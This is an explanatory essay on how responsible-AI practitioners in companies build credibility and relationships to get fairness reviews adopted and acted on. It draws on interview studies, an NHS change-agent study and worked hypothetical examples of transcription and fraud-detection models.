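# How responsible-AI practitioners build credibility and social capital to get fairness reviews adopted

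## What a fairness review is and why its adoption depends on persuasion

A fairness review checks, before or after launch, whether an AI product works worse for some groups of people or harms them. It ends in recommendations to the team that builds the product. Responsible-AI (RAI) practitioners carry out these reviews. They are employees who work on the fairness, safety or social effects of their company's AI, some as their formal job and some as volunteers on top of another one. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, estimates that most technology companies took up this kind of work around 2018.

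Few companies have given responsible-AI practitioners the power to make anyone cooperate with a review. The product team, meaning the managers, engineers and designers who own a product, decides what ships and when. It controls the data, engineering time and budget that a review needs, and it can usually launch the product whatever the review finds. So practitioners who want reviews to happen and lead to changes mostly have to rely on persuasion.

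The problems a fairness review looks for can be mundane. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people who build AI products. They gave those who asked for a definition of such problems a deliberately broad one: any case where a system performs differently for different groups in ways that people may consider undesirable. One interviewee worked on software that writes captions for photographs. It often labelled female doctors as nurses, and the team traced the fault to imbalances in the training data. The same developer recalled complaints about a system that recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major celebrities from others. Such problems can arise without anyone intending them, even in a system with good average accuracy.

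### One review, from request to recommendation

A hypothetical company is adding automatic transcription to the voice messages in its chat app. Launch is ten weeks away. The product manager, who runs the team's schedule and budget, writes to a responsible-AI practitioner and asks her to look at the feature.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that product teams often consulted RAI staff only once they had trained a model and were about to release it. Often, teams don't consult them at all. A practitioner told Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, that their team "had no actual responsibility for any product" and had to go out and find products to work on. Some companies require a review before release, but only a small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described such a rule.

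The practitioner next has to find out what the product does, what the team trained the model on, who will use it, and what happens to those users when it gets a word wrong. Only the product team can answer most of this. Written records are a poor substitute for the team's knowledge. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had met models that nobody at the company fully understood, because the original developers had left.

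Then she and the team choose which groups to compare. A technical director told Holstein and colleagues that people tend to start with ethnicity and gender, but that the groups that matter depend on the product. For software that grades essays, the important comparison may be between native speakers and everyone else. For transcription, accent, age and speech impairments are obvious candidates.

The next step is to measure the model's performance separately for each group, a standard method called disaggregated evaluation. In the hypothetical case, the practitioner gathers 10,000 test messages of equal length and labels them by accent, and an engineer on the product team runs the model on them. The model gets 6% of words wrong in the 9,500 messages from speakers whose accents are common in the training data, and 16% wrong in the other 500. The overall error rate, which is the only figure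 the product team had looked at until now, is 6.5%.

Real reviews seldom go so smoothly, because companies often don't know who belongs to which group. Some practitioners in Ahlawat and colleagues' study used language, region or postcode as stand-ins. Holstein and colleagues describe a team working on automated hiring that built a tool to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, then decided it was too unreliable to use. Access can also be a problem. One practitioner never got a test connection that matched the live product, and had to write scripts to collect the product's outputs from the outside.

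The practitioner in the example writes up the gap and recommends two remedies. One is a notice on transcripts that may be inaccurate, which an engineer could add in a day. The other is a new set of recordings from the affected speakers, which would be expensive and take months. This kind of split is common at companies with a settled review process, where Ahlawat and colleagues found that reviewers ask for essential changes before release and give slower ones a lower priority. Collecting more data is expensive, but it is also the usual remedy. In Holstein and colleagues' survey, 73% of respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem said the team had collected more training data.

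The product manager decides. In the example, she accepts the notice and puts the recordings on the list for a later version. A real case in Ahlawat and colleagues' study ended similarly. An RAI team reviewing a content-generating product wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs, but the product team saw the ability to handle them as a selling point. After some back and forth, the product team followed the cautious advice for other parts of the system but left the disputed function unchanged. The company had well-defined guidelines and release procedures, yet the applied scientist who described the case was also told, on joining a major launch with three months to go, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

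The same scientist thought product managers should have the last word, since somebody has to weigh fairness against cost and the model's usefulness to its users. Several others in the study also saw their role as supplying information and leaving the decision to the team. But teams may not act on the advice they receive. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms in which 80% had made recommendations that went unimplemented.

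"Adoption" covers both a team agreeing to a review and the team acting on it. Ahlawat and colleagues found that practitioners had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Fixing a problem often disrupts someone's plans, which measuring it doesn't necessarily do.

### Working without authority

Ali and colleagues call people in this position ethics entrepreneurs, meaning employees who try to establish new ethical practices in a company without the authority to impose them. They adapt the term from organisational sociology, where an institutional entrepreneur is someone who breaks with accepted practice and gathers enough allies to make another practice normal. Ethics entrepreneurs tend to have neither the money nor the rank that would help with this, so they rely on other people's goodwill.

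Credibility and social capital both matter here. Credibility is a product team's belief that a practitioner is competent, understands the team's constraints and means to help. The transcription team has to believe that the 16% figure is right and that the practitioner isn't trying to stop the launch. Social capital is the help, information and support that a person can get through relationships with others. For example, an engineer might mention to the practitioner over lunch that the launch has moved up by three weeks. A practitioner can have plenty of credibility and little social capital, or the reverse. A newcomer may be credible to anyone who reads her work but not yet know anyone who would warn her about a change of date.

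This kind of information is a large part of the job. One researcher told Ahlawat and colleagues that their team relied on "folk knowledge" to work out which products it should audit and which it couldn't yet. Without contacts, practitioners may be largely unknown. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms to ask about responsible-AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. The sample is tiny and made up of acquaintances, but the result is striking because product managers decide whether reviews lead to anything.

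Most of the companies in these studies had published principles on AI ethics, but practitioners still had to persuade people to act on them. The usual reason is decoupling, a gap between a company's stated policy and its practice, or between its practice and the results. The chat company has the first gap if it promises fair products but nobody tests the transcription model. It has the second if it tests every model and files the reports but doesn't fix the errors. Ali and colleagues, drawing on the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, argue that the second gap is becoming more common. Outsiders now watch companies closely enough that ignoring one's own policy looks like a moral failure. It is much easier to carry out a procedure that achieves little, especially where results are hard to measure, as they are with fairness.

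Ali and colleagues think it is too simple to call this work ethics washing, critics' term for hiring a few ethicists for show. In the companies they studied, practitioners did get products changed, but inconsistently. Whether a given problem got fixed could depend on office politics or on whether someone on the product team happened to care.

### Why teams that agree still don't act

Product teams rarely argue against fairness. Practitioners told Ali and colleagues that these teams were by and large "agreeable", and one who had worked at several companies said that everyone offered to help. One exception was a director at a large technology company who said he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that such issues rarely came up, although academics had publicly criticized his part of the business for racial bias. Practitioners' main complaint was that people agreed to do fairness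 work and then didn't do it, mostly because of what their employers ask of them.

Launch dates take priority over fairness reviews. Leaders set the dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and the product manager has to fit a review into the remaining time. One former employee of a large company remembered no antagonism from product teams, only pressure to release the product. Ahlawat and colleagues add that product teams usually plan in periods of two weeks to three months. A new dataset may take longer than that, so the work is repeatedly pushed to the next period.

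Late requests make this worse. A practitioner with a background in philosophy told Ali and colleagues that most of the anger at RAI reviews came from big suggestions arriving near the end, and that early involvement would remove it. He then asked why teams come so late. Ali and colleagues suggest that ethics and product work follow separate logics, which keep the two apart. In many cases, the reason may simply be that nothing in the team's schedule prompts it to come sooner.

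Many technology companies also choose a few headline numbers, such as revenue and monthly users, and judge every team by its contribution to them. These are often called "North Star" metrics. A practitioner who worked in trust and safety said that quarterly goals would get in the way however much people wanted to do a good job. Early in his career, somebody had advised him that getting the chief executive to make fairness a North Star metric would change everything.

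The hypothetical transcription model shows why fairness gains look small when judged by an overall error rate. Suppose the team spends months on new recordings and halves the error rate for the 500 disadvantaged messages, from 16% to 8%. The overall error rate falls from 6.5% to 6.1%. If the team instead ignores those messages and reduces the error rate for everyone else from 6% to 5.5%, the overall rate falls to just over 6.0%. The second project scores slightly better, though hardly anyone would notice the improvement. Almost by definition, improvements for a small group have little effect on an overall average. An engineer in Ahlawat and colleagues' study wanted to promote local civic content on a social platform and met resistance because the "little sliver of content" would not shift the product team's main goals.

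Ali and colleagues found that companies were likely to assess individuals on their contribution to headline metrics. An engineer who delays a launch to investigate a fairness concern therefore takes a career risk that they could avoid by shipping on time, and even a well-meaning engineer may choose to avoid it.

Many practitioners try to respond with numbers of their own, but these are hard to produce because the benefit of a fairness fix is often a harm that doesn't happen. A doctoral student who interned at a large technology company whose business depended on keeping users engaged had to prove that the platform would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He didn't see any evidence that strong while he was there, and meanwhile the company kept favouring whatever increased engagement. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that no argument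 about possible harm sounds like a promise to "contribute 20% to our main goal metric".

Even a good measurement can leave a team unsure what to do. When one practitioner recommended software that compares a model's performance across groups, the engineers asked him whether the pass mark was 80%, 85% or something else. Often no law or standard set one, and he couldn't simply make one up, because the acceptable gap depends on what the product does and to whom. Engineers who are used to working to targets may not regard fairness as a goal if it has no number.

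Some teams also expect fairness work to make their model less accurate overall. The trust and safety practitioner often met this worry, and said that in practice his suggestions had not degraded anyone's model. That is one man's experience, and the trade-off is surely real for some products. But whether or not the fear is justified, a practitioner has to spend time calming it before anyone will start.

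The practitioners' own rewards are little better. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), 11 of the 26 interviewees volunteered for RAI work outside their official job, and one interviewee said that many volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance evaluations. In *RAI Advocacy* (Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2025), an employee complained that leaders claimed to love RAI but left it out of the objectives the company used to recognise people's work.

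Senior leaders could change nearly all of this by putting a review into the schedule, adding fairness to the headline metrics, or promoting people for finding problems. Practitioners can't do any of these things themselves, so they rely on relationships instead. Those relationships are fragile because reorganisations break them up and speaking out carries personal risks.

### Where the evidence comes from

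Most of the evidence on how practitioners win cooperation comes from interviews with them, much of it from four studies. Rakova and colleagues asked how a company's structure helps or hinders the work. Ali and colleagues asked why announced principles so seldom become practice. Ahlawat and colleagues separated whether practitioners manage to establish a procedure from whether the procedure then changes a product, two questions that others tend to conflate. Duran and colleagues studied what advocates say and do to persuade people, and grouped it into 14 strategies for five recurring challenges.

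| Study | Interviews | Where people worked | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | 19 organisations; 21 of the 26 people were in the United States | 15 with an official RAI role, 11 volunteers |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 employees or more | Mostly current or former RAI staff; 4 machine-learning workers outside RAI |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 | 8 technology companies; everyone was in the United States | 21 full-time employees, 5 contractors or volunteers |
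| Duran and colleagues | 22 | 16 at one company, 6 elsewhere; United States and Canada | 8 with RAI in their job description, 6 formal volunteers, 8 who spoke up as issues arose |

Rakova and colleagues held their interviews in late 2019 and also ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference. Ali and colleagues spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Ahlawat and colleagues held interviews between February and July 2023, when companies were rushing to add generative AI to their products.

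The four studies include 99 interviews in all, but these may represent fewer than 99 people, because the field is small and the same person could have taken part in more than one study. All four teams found people partly by asking participants to suggest others, so the samples lean towards people who know one another and care about the subject. Many people also refused. Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 people to get 25 participants, and some of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Rakova and colleagues could record only 11 of their interviews and took written notes for the rest. Two of *RAI Advocacy*'s authors work at the company that supplied 16 of its 22 participants. This probably made the conversations franker, but it also means that most of the strategies come from one corporate culture, although the six participants from elsewhere described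 very similar experiences.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the product teams' own perspective. Apart from the four machine-learning workers in Ali and colleagues' sample, the accounts of product teams come from responsible-AI practitioners. When an advocate says that a certain phrase won a team over, the team might well remember it differently, or not remember the phrase. Duran and colleagues warn that their participants may have misremembered events or presented themselves in a good light.

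The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues covers 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who do AI work in industry, the earliest from 2019. They found the studies by searching computer-science and other databases between October 2024 and August 2025 and following up the citations. All nine authors had written papers that qualified for the review, and five work at Microsoft Research, so they were reviewing their own field.

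They found that awareness has grown. In papers from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work before a researcher asked them about it. Later papers report this much less often. Some of the better evidence comes from a study that interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. In the early papers, someone might find a bias by accident or start an informal check after a casual chat at work. Since 2023, more practitioners have described established procedures for fairness testing.

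Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often give RAI work a lower priority than the rest of AI development. The two findings are compatible, because a company can know about a problem without assigning engineers to fix it. The count is limited evidence, since it measures papers rather than companies, covers the whole period, and includes many interviews with the people most likely to feel neglected. But Deng and colleagues find the same complaint in papers from 2024 and 2025, and an older survey by Holstein and colleagues suggests that people outside RAI teams see the problem too. Of the 267 respondents, all working on machine-learning products, 21% said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", and 36% said "not at all".

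The 161 papers share most of the weaknesses of the four interview studies. Interviews were the main method in 106, while 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops and only two included a controlled experiment. So hardly anyone has tried different approaches on similar product teams and compared the results, and advice about which approach works best depends on practitioners' judgement of their own successes. The participants are also mostly Western. Deng and colleagues count 130 papers with participants from the United States and just 9 with participants from Asia, although they report a lower American share elsewhere in their review.

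The studies are also ageing. Most cover older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that predict or classify, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings apply to generative AI or to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic that build the most advanced models. The political climate has changed since Duran and colleagues did their interviews, when US policy favoured responsible AI. They note that advocacy may look different in companies keen to follow a political shift.

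## Choosing which people and products to start with

Practitioners who can't require teams to do fairness reviews have to decide where to ask first. They need to find people who can agree to a review and products where a review would do some good. These don't always go together, since the most receptive team may own the product least likely to cause harm.

### Finding out who decides

The product manager is usually the first person to look for, because they control the schedule and budget and can approve spending that a friendly engineer can't. When a company had set nothing aside for fairness work, such as relabelling an old dataset, practitioners in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* sometimes tried to get the product team to pay for it from the project's budget.

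But product managers often rely on someone else's judgement. "Dave", a practitioner in trust and safety, got to know people on a team partly to find out whether one of them "just tends to have a lot of influence". He then worked with the team's manager and a machine-learning engineer who knew the team to decide who needed to attend when he presented his results. On the hypothetical transcription team, the influential person might be a senior speech engineer whom everyone consults before changing the model. If she misses the meeting, hears about the 16% error rate second-hand and doubts it, the product manager will probably doubt it too.

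Executives have their own trusted sources. One advocate described to Duran and colleagues a way to approach a leader who cares most about customer feedback. The advocate would find out who usually brings that leader customer insights, help set up sessions with a stronger focus on responsible AI, and have that person present the results. The leader would then hear about responsible AI from someone familiar. The advocate gave this as an illustration, so it isn't evidence that the method has worked. Others took an issue up the management chain, winning agreement at each level before going to the next. This is slower, but no manager learns about the problem from their own boss.

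In a large company it may be unclear who the decision-maker is, especially when several teams share a model. For *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There* (2025), Moharana, Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 people at one large technology company about how their AI work affects users with disabilities. One data scientist's team had built a content-creation app on another team's generative model and delivered it to outside customers. The data scientist didn't know whether the app team, the model team or the customers were responsible for dealing with output that favoured some groups. A manager of user-experience designers described a software team and a hardware team passing an accessibility fault back and forth "like a hot potato". In such cases, a product manager can agree to a review in good faith and still have no power to change the model.

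Some responsible-AI teams start by listing their company's models. Ahlawat and colleagues found practitioners recording what data went into each model, where the company used it and who owned it. One team surveyed model owners and engineers as the first step of a wider risk assessment. Companies rarely give this work priority, and it is dull, but practitioners can use the list to find out whom to contact. They can also see which products depend on the same model, and so where one conversation might replace several.

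### Picking the first products

Practitioners choose early projects partly to build support for their own team. Ahlawat and colleagues found that they favoured widely used products, easy fixes in small products, and crises.

Eight of the 26 interviewees described choosing to work on widely used products, because that work gets noticed and they can point to the number of people it affects. Some looked for "high-leverage" models, whose outputs feed into many other parts of a platform, so that a single fix would reach all of those parts. But more people have a stake in a popular product's launch date and headline metrics. The applied scientist whose colleagues said the findings wouldn't matter was working on a high-priority launch of this kind.

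The number of users is also a poor guide to harm. Suppose the hypothetical chat company has a model that recommends stickers to 40 million people and another that suspends 30,000 accounts a year for suspected fraud. Ranking products by reach would put the sticker model first, even though bias there is a nuisance and bias in the fraud model could cut off people who run a business through the app. Ahlawat and colleagues make the related criticism that ethics work across the field tends to narrow to likely regulation, crises and problems that affect large groups of users or products.

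Fairness work is easier to start in small products. Four interviewees said they had pursued simple fixes in products that fewer people used or noticed. Nobody had thought much about fairness there, so the interviewees could try out an idea quickly, and a failed experiment did little damage. Some began at hackathons, events where employees build something outside their normal work. But a small fix helps few people, and it may not impress the manager of a large product, who can reasonably say that the method hasn't been tested on a real workload.

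When journalists criticise a product, or an election is close and the company fears trouble, teams that had no time for a review may suddenly ask for one. Practitioners told Ahlawat and colleagues that responding well to these crises made a very clear case for investing in their team. But they had built their tools in a hurry for one product and couldn't readily use them on the next. The urgent work also took time from developing reusable tools and written methods that would have made later reviews easier.

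Nobody has tested which of these is the best place to start. A small product seems the safest place to test a new method, as long as the practitioner has already decided which important product comes next. One product manager on an ethics team had a similar plan on a larger scale, in which the team would work on 20 high-priority products while building the infrastructure to repeat the work across the company.

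### Willing teams and risky products

Practitioners tend to work with people who welcome them. Ali and colleagues found that they worked closely with product teams who cared and sometimes gave up entirely on those who were indifferent or frustrated. Some difficult teams became defensive, while others acknowledged a criticism but said they wouldn't act on it. Others said the problem was somebody else's and tried to hand over all the work, which couldn't succeed because only the product team understood the model well enough.

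Practitioners have good reason to be selective, because a willing team answers questions and gives access to the product. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees had spent a lot of time after joining the company looking for people who would let them try an idea on a product. Practitioners also sometimes lost time on teams that had neither the interest nor the staff. An advocate who had worked with everyone from allies to people who didn't care told Duran and colleagues that working with people who didn't care was draining. Because their time was also limited, this advocate now worked mostly with people who cared.

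The teams most willing to work with fairness practitioners don't necessarily have the riskiest products. One director saw no need for the fairness team, even though his part of the business had been publicly criticized and almost everything he oversaw relied on automation. He told Ali and colleagues that small teams couldn't audit every product and that each product team had its own standards. He was right that small teams can't audit everything, but that makes the choice of products more important. If practitioners work only with volunteers, they will never review his products.

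Suppose a practitioner has 24 weeks. A review with a willing team takes four weeks and always goes ahead. A resistant team takes twelve weeks of meetings and reminders, and half the time no review happens. She can finish six reviews with willing teams, or try two resistant teams and expect to finish one. With these invented numbers, a resistant team is worth the effort only if reviewing its product would do more than six times as much good as reviewing a willing team's. A difference that large is easy to believe between the fraud model and the stickers, but harder to believe between two similar shopping features, and harder still if the resistant team is likely to ignore the findings.

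To make this comparison, a practitioner needs some idea of the risks before she has reviewed anything. Some of the more established teams in Ahlawat and colleagues' study ranked their company's models by how worrying they looked. One interviewee described "a very light high-level ranking" of the main areas of concern. Such a ranking will contain mistakes, but a practitioner can still use it to notice if she has spent six months on models in the bottom half because her friends work on them.

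Ahlawat and colleagues report that some product teams that used to cooperate may no longer do so under economic pressure. A programme that depends entirely on two enthusiastic managers is therefore more vulnerable than the practitioner running it may realise.

### Which relationships help

The best figures on how relationships affect workplace change come from hospitals and clinics in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). *Change Agents, Networks, and Institutions* (Battilana and Casciaro, 2012) follows 68 projects that clinical managers started there in 2004 and 2005. A quarter of these managers were doctors, and the rest were nurses or other health professionals. All had signed up for a two-week business-school course that required them to carry out a change they chose at work. Much like ethics entrepreneurs, they were volunteers trying to persuade colleagues, although many ethics entrepreneurs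 have less formal authority.

During the course, the managers listed their contacts and rated how well those contacts knew one another. A year after the projects began, they rated how far the change had become standard practice on a five-point scale. The researchers checked the answers with two colleagues of each manager.

Projects had higher adoption scores when colleagues consulted their managers. The researchers counted the people who regularly came to a manager for advice and subtracted the people whose advice the manager sought. Each additional person in this difference was associated with an adoption score about 0.33 points higher. That is a fair amount, since the scores' standard deviation, a measure of how much projects typically differed, was 0.82. The managers' formal rank had no detectable effect.

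Rank may still matter. Everyone in the sample was a middle or senior manager, so the result is weak evidence of how a junior analyst would fare. The managers also reported the advice counts themselves, and colleagues may consult capable people who would have run a good project anyway.

*The Network Secrets of Great Change Agents* (2013), an article for managers by Battilana and Casciaro, describes John, a senior doctor who wanted nurses to run assessments before operations. He had been at the hospital for less than a year, met a lot of resistance and nearly gave up. Then Carol, a nurse with much less seniority, offered to help. Colleagues relied on her to explain hospital politics, and she knew many of the people whose support John needed and eventually won them over. A new responsible-AI practitioner is in a similar position, usually without John's rank, and would do well to look for a well-connected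 colleague like Carol.

The researchers also compared close-knit networks, in which a person's contacts know one another, with bridging networks, in which they mostly don't. Which worked better depended on how far the change broke with established practice, which in the NHS mainly meant how far it challenged the dominance of doctors and hospitals. For example, letting nurses decide when a patient could go home challenged that dominance, but a computerised booking system did not.

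Battilana and Casciaro's coefficients imply that managers with close-knit networks scored about 0.46 points lower on the five-point scale than managers with bridging networks when a change broke with practice more than most, and about 0.60 points higher when it broke with practice less than most. ("More", "less", "close-knit" and "bridging" each mean one standard deviation from the average.) Adding this pattern to the statistical model raised the share of the variation in adoption that it explained from 22% to 29%. The shape of a manager's network therefore influenced these projects, but other factors accounted for most of the difference between success and failure.

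Battilana and Casciaro attribute the difference to how much opposition a change provokes. People in a close-knit group trust one another, and when little is at stake they encourage doubtful members to go along. When a change threatens someone's authority, the same group can unite against it. Uniting is harder for opponents who don't know each other, and a person with separate contacts can choose whom to approach first and with what argument. One nurse who wanted nurse-led discharge started with hospital management, who had a government target for waiting times. She then went to the nurses, who wanted a stronger voice. She approached the doctors last and told them they would have less routine work.

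Adding error rates by accent to a test report that engineers already produce is like the booking system, because it doesn't take power from anyone. A practitioner with a few close colleagues on the team can probably get it done. A launch gate, a check that a product must pass before release, is more like nurse-led discharge, because it takes a decision away from the people who have always made it. For that, she would want separate contacts in product management, engineering and the legal department. If she lacks them, Battilana and Casciaro suggest sharing the lead with someone who has them. She can give each group a different reason, but the reasons should be consistent, because colleagues forward each other's messages.

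In *Overcoming Resistance to Organizational Change*, Battilana and Casciaro (2013) used the same 68 projects to study managers' ties to influential colleagues. Close ties to undecided colleagues made adoption more likely, whatever the change. Close ties to outright opponents helped when the change departed little from established practice, but for more disruptive changes the benefit shrank and the ties could become a handicap.

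The interviews suggest why. One doctor wanted to put a physiotherapist in charge of a rehabilitation unit. An undecided colleague said that knowing and liking the doctor made it impossible to be among those who stopped her. A manager who attempted the same change elsewhere said an old friend's opposition was "a bit hard on me", and her project failed. Friendship had put pressure on her as well as on her opponents. Close ties to people who already supported a change made no difference, because those people helped anyway.

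This suggests that a practitioner will probably achieve more in an hour with a product manager who thinks fairness matters but worries about the launch date than in another hour with an enthusiast. Battilana and Casciaro also advise hearing opponents out, since they may be right. An engineer who objects to a fairness test, for example, may know something about the data that the practitioner doesn't.

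It is unclear how far these findings apply to technology companies. Both settings have self-appointed reformers who rely on informal influence, but the NHS was a large public service with settled professional roles, while technology companies tend to have looser hierarchies and frequent reorganisations. Battilana and Casciaro call for comparisons with other settings, and their reports of the same patterns in law firms and software companies are anecdotal. All three publications also rest on the same 68 projects, so they amount to one study. That sample is too small to support their claim to managers that the network factors "dramatically improved" the odds of success. Cultivating undecided colleagues takes little effort and is sensible in any case, but the advice about the shape of one's network is more of a hypothesis.

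### Specialists at the centre or inside product teams

Where a specialist sits in the company probably affects which relationships she can form. In a central team, she deals with many product groups that may hardly know each other, while in a product team she works every day with people who all know each other, and she learns about plans earlier. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics teams within product or engineering organisations knew more about upcoming work and could set their quarterly goals based on its risks.

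At the company that Moharana and colleagues studied, product teams checked their own work against detailed accessibility guidelines, which cover things like captions and screen readers. A central team usually reviewed products against the responsible-AI guidelines, which were broader and changed more often. Leaders had to approve exceptions to either set of guidelines.

Problems affecting disabled users got past both the accessibility and responsible-AI processes. One voice product had no captions, a basic accessibility requirement, and people panicked when they realised. The manager who described this blamed the lack of an accessibility representative to oversee the work. On the responsible-AI side, a safety analyst said that testing covered gender, race and religion but never focused on disability. Another analyst asked a team whose software detected people in images and video whether they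 had tested it on people with bodily differences, and the team seemed confused by the question. When a generative model produced demeaning pictures of disabled people, staff often couldn't tell which process should deal with it.

The guidelines differed in age, detail and subject, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two arrangements, but it does suggest how each can fail. A product team that checks its own work may have nobody who knows what to look for. One manager estimated that 80% of the people on his project had no experience of accessibility. A central team may know its subject well but still miss anything that isn't on its usual list.

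One compromise is to have a specialist join a product team temporarily. An engineering manager building a communication tool found machine-learning experts who cared about accessibility and asked them to correct the team's mistakes. This worked, but the manager doubted that it would scale. Ahlawat and colleagues describe an ethics team that had tried working inside product teams on its last few projects. It joined each at a different stage, with different access and resources, so it had to start from scratch every time. Other teams gave each product group a named contact, which takes less staff time. A company with only a few specialists might reasonably keep them together, give every product team a contact, and place someone full-time only with the riskiest products.

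Practitioners seldom get to choose which people and products they start with, and the arrangement they find may not last. A researcher told Moharana and colleagues that technology companies alternate between central and distributed responsibility. At this company, a shift toward distributed responsibility had split part of a central team into small teams inside individual products. A product manager who had worked there for more than ten years remembered central accessibility experts holding office hours, but had more recently found only templates and self-service tools.

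### Other advocates as allies

Colleagues who already care about responsible AI are the easiest allies to find, and many practitioners organise them into informal networks. One advocate told Duran and colleagues that their company's community had proved useful when teams began shipping generative AI features. Nobody knew how to review these features, so members worked it out together and took what they learned back to their own teams. Another advocate wanted to pool the efforts of people who had already started something, to win a budget. A third valued how the subject connected employees who would otherwise never have spoken. Moharana and colleagues likewise found that staff turned to volunteer and community groups for help addressing the needs of disabled users.

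These networks are limited because their members mostly agree already, and in the NHS research, getting closer to supporters did nothing for the hospital projects. A practitioner could meet regularly with fellow advocates and be no closer to a review of the fraud model. The members' relationships outside the network are more useful. A member who works in payments, for example, can tell the practitioner who the fraud team's manager listens to, and perhaps introduce her to an undecided engineer there.

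## Earning a reputation with product teams over time

An introduction from a colleague gets a practitioner a first conversation with a product team. The team decides whether it wants another based on what she does for it, and it forms that judgement slowly, over a series of small interactions. Typically, she starts by doing something small and useful for the team, then delivers a result as promised. That team then recommends her to another, and her next invitation comes earlier.

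### From a first conversation to an earlier invitation

At the hypothetical chat company, a fellow advocate introduces the practitioner to an undecided engineer on the team whose model suspends accounts for suspected fraud. In this first meeting, the engineer mostly learns what kind of person she is. If she asks what worries the team and when it is busiest, he learns that she is interested in his problems. If she opens with a list of things the team should be doing, or meets him only because a journalist has just written about wrongful suspensions, he sees her as an inspector and may continue to do so.

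The engineer mentions that the team is behind on appeals from suspended users. The practitioner offers to spend two days reading 300 of them and finds that 90 came from people who had only changed their phone number, a problem the engineer can fix with one new rule. The team now knows she will do dull work and understands the product well enough to help. She also gets her first look at the people the model wrongly suspends. This kind of help can fail if the team didn't need it, as with an unrequested slide deck on AI principles. If it goes too well, the team may keep sending her appeals and never think of her for anything else.

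The delivered result is her first fairness work. She promises to compare wrongful suspensions by language within two weeks, and does. In a random sample of 500 suspended accounts, 400 belong to people who write in the company's main language, and 20 of those (5%) turn out to be legitimate. Of the 100 that belong to people who write in other languages, 15 (15%) are legitimate. The team learns that she meets deadlines and, once an engineer has rerun the analysis, that her numbers hold up. Mistakes do a lot of damage at this stage. If ten of those 15 people were fraudsters, the gap disappears, and she loses most of the goodwill she earned by reading appeals. She would do well to point out the doubtful cases herself.

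Some weeks later, the engineer tells the manager of the payments team that the responsible-AI practitioner was worth talking to. The manager can't easily judge her methods, but he knows the engineer, who had similar deadlines and got through a fairness review without trouble. The recommendation may never come if the engineer changes jobs first. The engineer might also recommend her for the wrong reason, calling her easy to work with because she found nothing awkward.

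The payments team then invites her in while it is still choosing training data for a new model, five months before launch, compared with the ten weeks the transcription team gave her. That leaves time for even an expensive remedy such as new data, and other teams see that asking her early is normal. But the manager may want her name on the launch documents more than her advice. Or she may have accepted so many invitations that she arrives late and unprepared, and has to start rebuilding her reputation.

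### How AI ethics teams build a reputation

Real practitioners describe most of these steps, though seldom in such a neat order. Sixteen of the 26 people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed stressed relationships with product teams, largely as a way to find out what those teams were planning. Twelve talked about building their own team's reputation by showing people its finished work. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, so they can't show how any one relationship developed from month to month.

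Several ethics teams gave talks and workshops, some on ways to measure fairness and others on well-known failures of technology ethics. One interviewee started a workshop programme without being asked, having decided, "I'm going to just make this my problem right now." This person spread the word through people they already knew and ran a pilot. Five interviewees described productive collaborations that grew out of informal conversations or educational events.

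People remember workshops that led to a project better than those that led to nothing, and workshops tend to attract people who are already interested. A talk shows only that the practitioner knows the subject, so a sceptical manager will probably find finished work more persuasive, because it shows that she can get something done on a product with real deadlines.

Eight interviewees, including engineers and research scientists, took on relationship-building outside their formal jobs because their teams didn't have enough product managers or other leaders to do it. One applied researcher, an early hire on a new ethics team, spent much of their time this way. Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that such tactics can work but take significant time away from measuring and fixing problems. For example, if everyone on a team of four spent one day a week on coffees and workshops, the team would lose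 four working days a week, most of one person's time.

Neglecting relationships can also create extra work. Four interviewees described product teams that made decisions about ethical questions without consulting the ethics team. Sometimes the cause was disorganisation. In other cases, the product team believed it knew its own system best and resented outsiders telling it "what's right on our platform". The results included duplicated work and poorly designed fixes, some of which the ethics staff had to redo. Some of the time spent having coffee with product teams presumably saves time on such repairs.

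Ahlawat and colleagues didn't compare practitioners who invested in relationships with similar ones who didn't. Better comparisons come from the army, university laboratories and hospitals, where researchers have watched specialists try to influence people with other priorities.

### Getting acquainted before the first conflict

The US Army employs mental health professionals to treat soldiers with conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder. They can recommend that a soldier avoid certain duties, but they depend on the soldier's commander to follow the advice, and commanders often don't want to. NNED, an American behavioural health network, describes clashes over recommendations that kept soldiers out of field exercises. Commanders felt these absences made their units less ready to deploy, while the clinicians considered them essential to recovery.

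*Rapid Relationality* (DiBenigno, 2020) examines how some of these clinicians came to influence commanders over whom they had no formal authority. DiBenigno observed both groups at work and traced the histories of 56 clinician-commander pairs. Clinicians who gained regular cooperation had built the relationship during a short period at the start. If they were too slow, a major conflict or a series of minor ones could prevent them from establishing influence. Because nobody could predict when a conflict would come, clinicians did not know how long they had to build the relationship.

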